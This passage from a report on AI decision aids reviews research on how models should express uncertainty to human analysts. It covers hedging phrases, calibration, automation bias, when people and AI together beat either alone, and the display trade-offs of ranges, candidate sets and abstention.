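Developers are now building analysts' tools on large language models, which can express their uncertainty in ordinary sentences. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report for the US Department of Energy, discusses how to match analysts' trust in such tools to the tools' reliability.

Small differences in wording can affect that trust. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimate how accurate language models are, and that longer explanations make them surer of an answer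 even when the answer is no more accurate.

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The CALIBER experiments showed that developers can train a model to state confidence close to its accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but this works much less well on obscure facts.

Admitting uncertainty increased the road-salting players' trust, though many organisations fear it will do the opposite. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments published in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website. People read facts such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

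### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it, or to overlook what it didn't flag. The people who labelled hard images less accurately when they saw the model's top answer made the first mistake. A dispatcher who ignores a caller's report of smoke because the system sent no alert would make the second.

Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that errors accumulate through the targeting process when people trust decision aids beyond their tested reliability. The argument is plausible, but some of its examples are weak. Mackiewicz attributes the 2021 Kabul strike to automated analysis of the car's movements, but the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved. Public accounts of strikes rarely show whether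 the operators would have decided differently without the software.

People can trust AI too little as well as too much, so telling them to trust it less isn't a general remedy. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In the emotion task, the model's top-ranked answer was right 67% of the time, while people who saw its conformal sets were right 59% of the time. They would have done better by always choosing the top-ranked answer, but the display didn't show them which one it was.

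*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's confidence in their own judgment drifted towards the AI's average confidence, which made the overconfident majority worse calibrated. In its own experiment, 300 novices learned to spot cancerous white blood cells. They estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous, then saw the output of a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the model's verdict.

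When the participants later worked without the AI, only the first group was better calibrated. Its calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. All three groups were about 3 to 4 points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display seems to have taught people to stop giving extreme answers. The model's output appeared only after each person had answered, so the experiment doesn't show which display would lead to the best decisions with the AI's help. But it suggests that training software and operational software may need different displays.

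### When a person and an AI beat either alone

Suppose a model labels 100 images. On 80 of them it is confident and right 95% of the time, and on the other 20 it is unsure and right half the time. Alone, it gets 86 right. An analyst who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of image gets 75 right.

If the analyst decides the 20 uncertain images and leaves the rest to the model, together they get 91 right, more than either could alone. But the analyst has to know which 20 images are uncertain. If the display shows only labels, and the analyst overrules the model on 20 images picked at random, the expected total is about 84, which is worse than the model alone.

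Now suppose a newer model is right on 80% of the uncertain images. It gets 92 images right on its own, and passing the uncertain ones to the analyst lowers the total to 91. The analyst should now take over only when conditions have changed or when they have information the model lacks.

Experiments broadly fit this arithmetic. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 of them and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Cresswell and colleagues found the same split, with people using conformal sets beating the model's first answer on the flashed objects but not on the other two tasks.

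Most of these experiments used AI from before 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, so a person's corrections probably now do harm on average in more tasks. That is a reason to divide the work between people and AI, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for radiology, and a stated probability is one basis for doing so. But averages from familiar conditions don't settle who should decide in unfamiliar ones. On the corrupted images with the longest sets, the model's top answer was right for one image in ten, while unaided people were right about half the time.

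### Objections from users

Uncertainty information can overload people like any other information. On the easy corrupted images, for example, people did worse with a long list of candidates than with one answer. Designers can reduce the burden by showing only the uncertainty that could change the decision. If the river town's model puts the chance of a flood between 12% and 18%, the whole range is above the council's 10% threshold, so the council can ignore the uncertainty. If the range is 4% to 18%, the council needs to see it. The mayor, who evacuates only above 15%, needs to see the range in both cases. This works only if the software has each user's threshold, which few organisations have written down.

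A wrong figure can also be worse than none. In the Army's target-hunting game, people were slower with swapped reliability labels than with no labels. Leaving probabilities off the screen, as some engineers would for this reason, doesn't make users suspend judgment. Fischhoff and Slovic's participants were at least 60% confident even in tasks where they did no better than chance, and a box marked "tank" looks certain. It is more honest to show a probability only for conditions in which someone has checked it. In other conditions, the display could state the mismatch, for example that the developers tested the model on clear images and this image is cloudy.

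Commanders often want one answer. At a 2013 meeting of meteorologists, Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers complained about receiving 61 models of a storm's track. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said, as quoted by LeClerc. Walsh was right that 61 models were too many, but a recommendation alone doesn't show the probability threshold it depends on. An instruction to evacuate at a 12% chance of a flood would suit the town's council but not its mayor. A short message can give both the recommendation and the reasoning: "Evacuate. The chance of a flood is 12%, and leaving is cheaper above 10%."

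When a system abstains, somebody has to take the cases it declines, which supporters of abstention sometimes forget. If a model processes 500 images a night and refers 100 of them to analysts who can check only 50, the other 50 will go unexamined, and the analysts should know which ones. A system that often abstains during a crisis will also hand over most of its work when people have the least time.

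### How well each item has held up

The eight items differ greatly in how much evidence supports them:

| What a system could report | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| A probability for a defined event | Better decisions in the road-salting game, and fewer stalls among pilots |
| A set of candidate answers | Greater accuracy when the set is short, and little or no gain when it is very long |
| A range | Little loss of trust, in experiments that didn't ask people to decide anything |
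| An abstention | Indirect: people did worse with a bad answer than with none |
| Quality of sources | Mixed: wrong labels clearly did harm, while the gain from right ones could have been chance |
| Independence of sources | Argument only, though people do fail to notice shared sources |
| Coverage | Argument only |
| Rival hypotheses | Argument and case histories |
| Evidence that would change the answer | Argument, and a requirement in ICD 203 |

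Most of the experimental evidence is for the items that fit in a single number or a short list, which are also the easiest to test. The items that would have mattered most in Minab, Kabul and southern Israel are supported largely by argument rather than experiments. The arithmetic for coverage is sound, but it shows how a rational reader should use the information, and a tired duty officer may not use it that way.

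Nobody seems to have tested whether marking the areas without sensors changes people's decisions. Researchers could do this cheaply by adapting the road-salting game to the town with two tributaries, marking the river without gauges in grey for half the players, and counting how many in each group stay home when the gauges give no warning.
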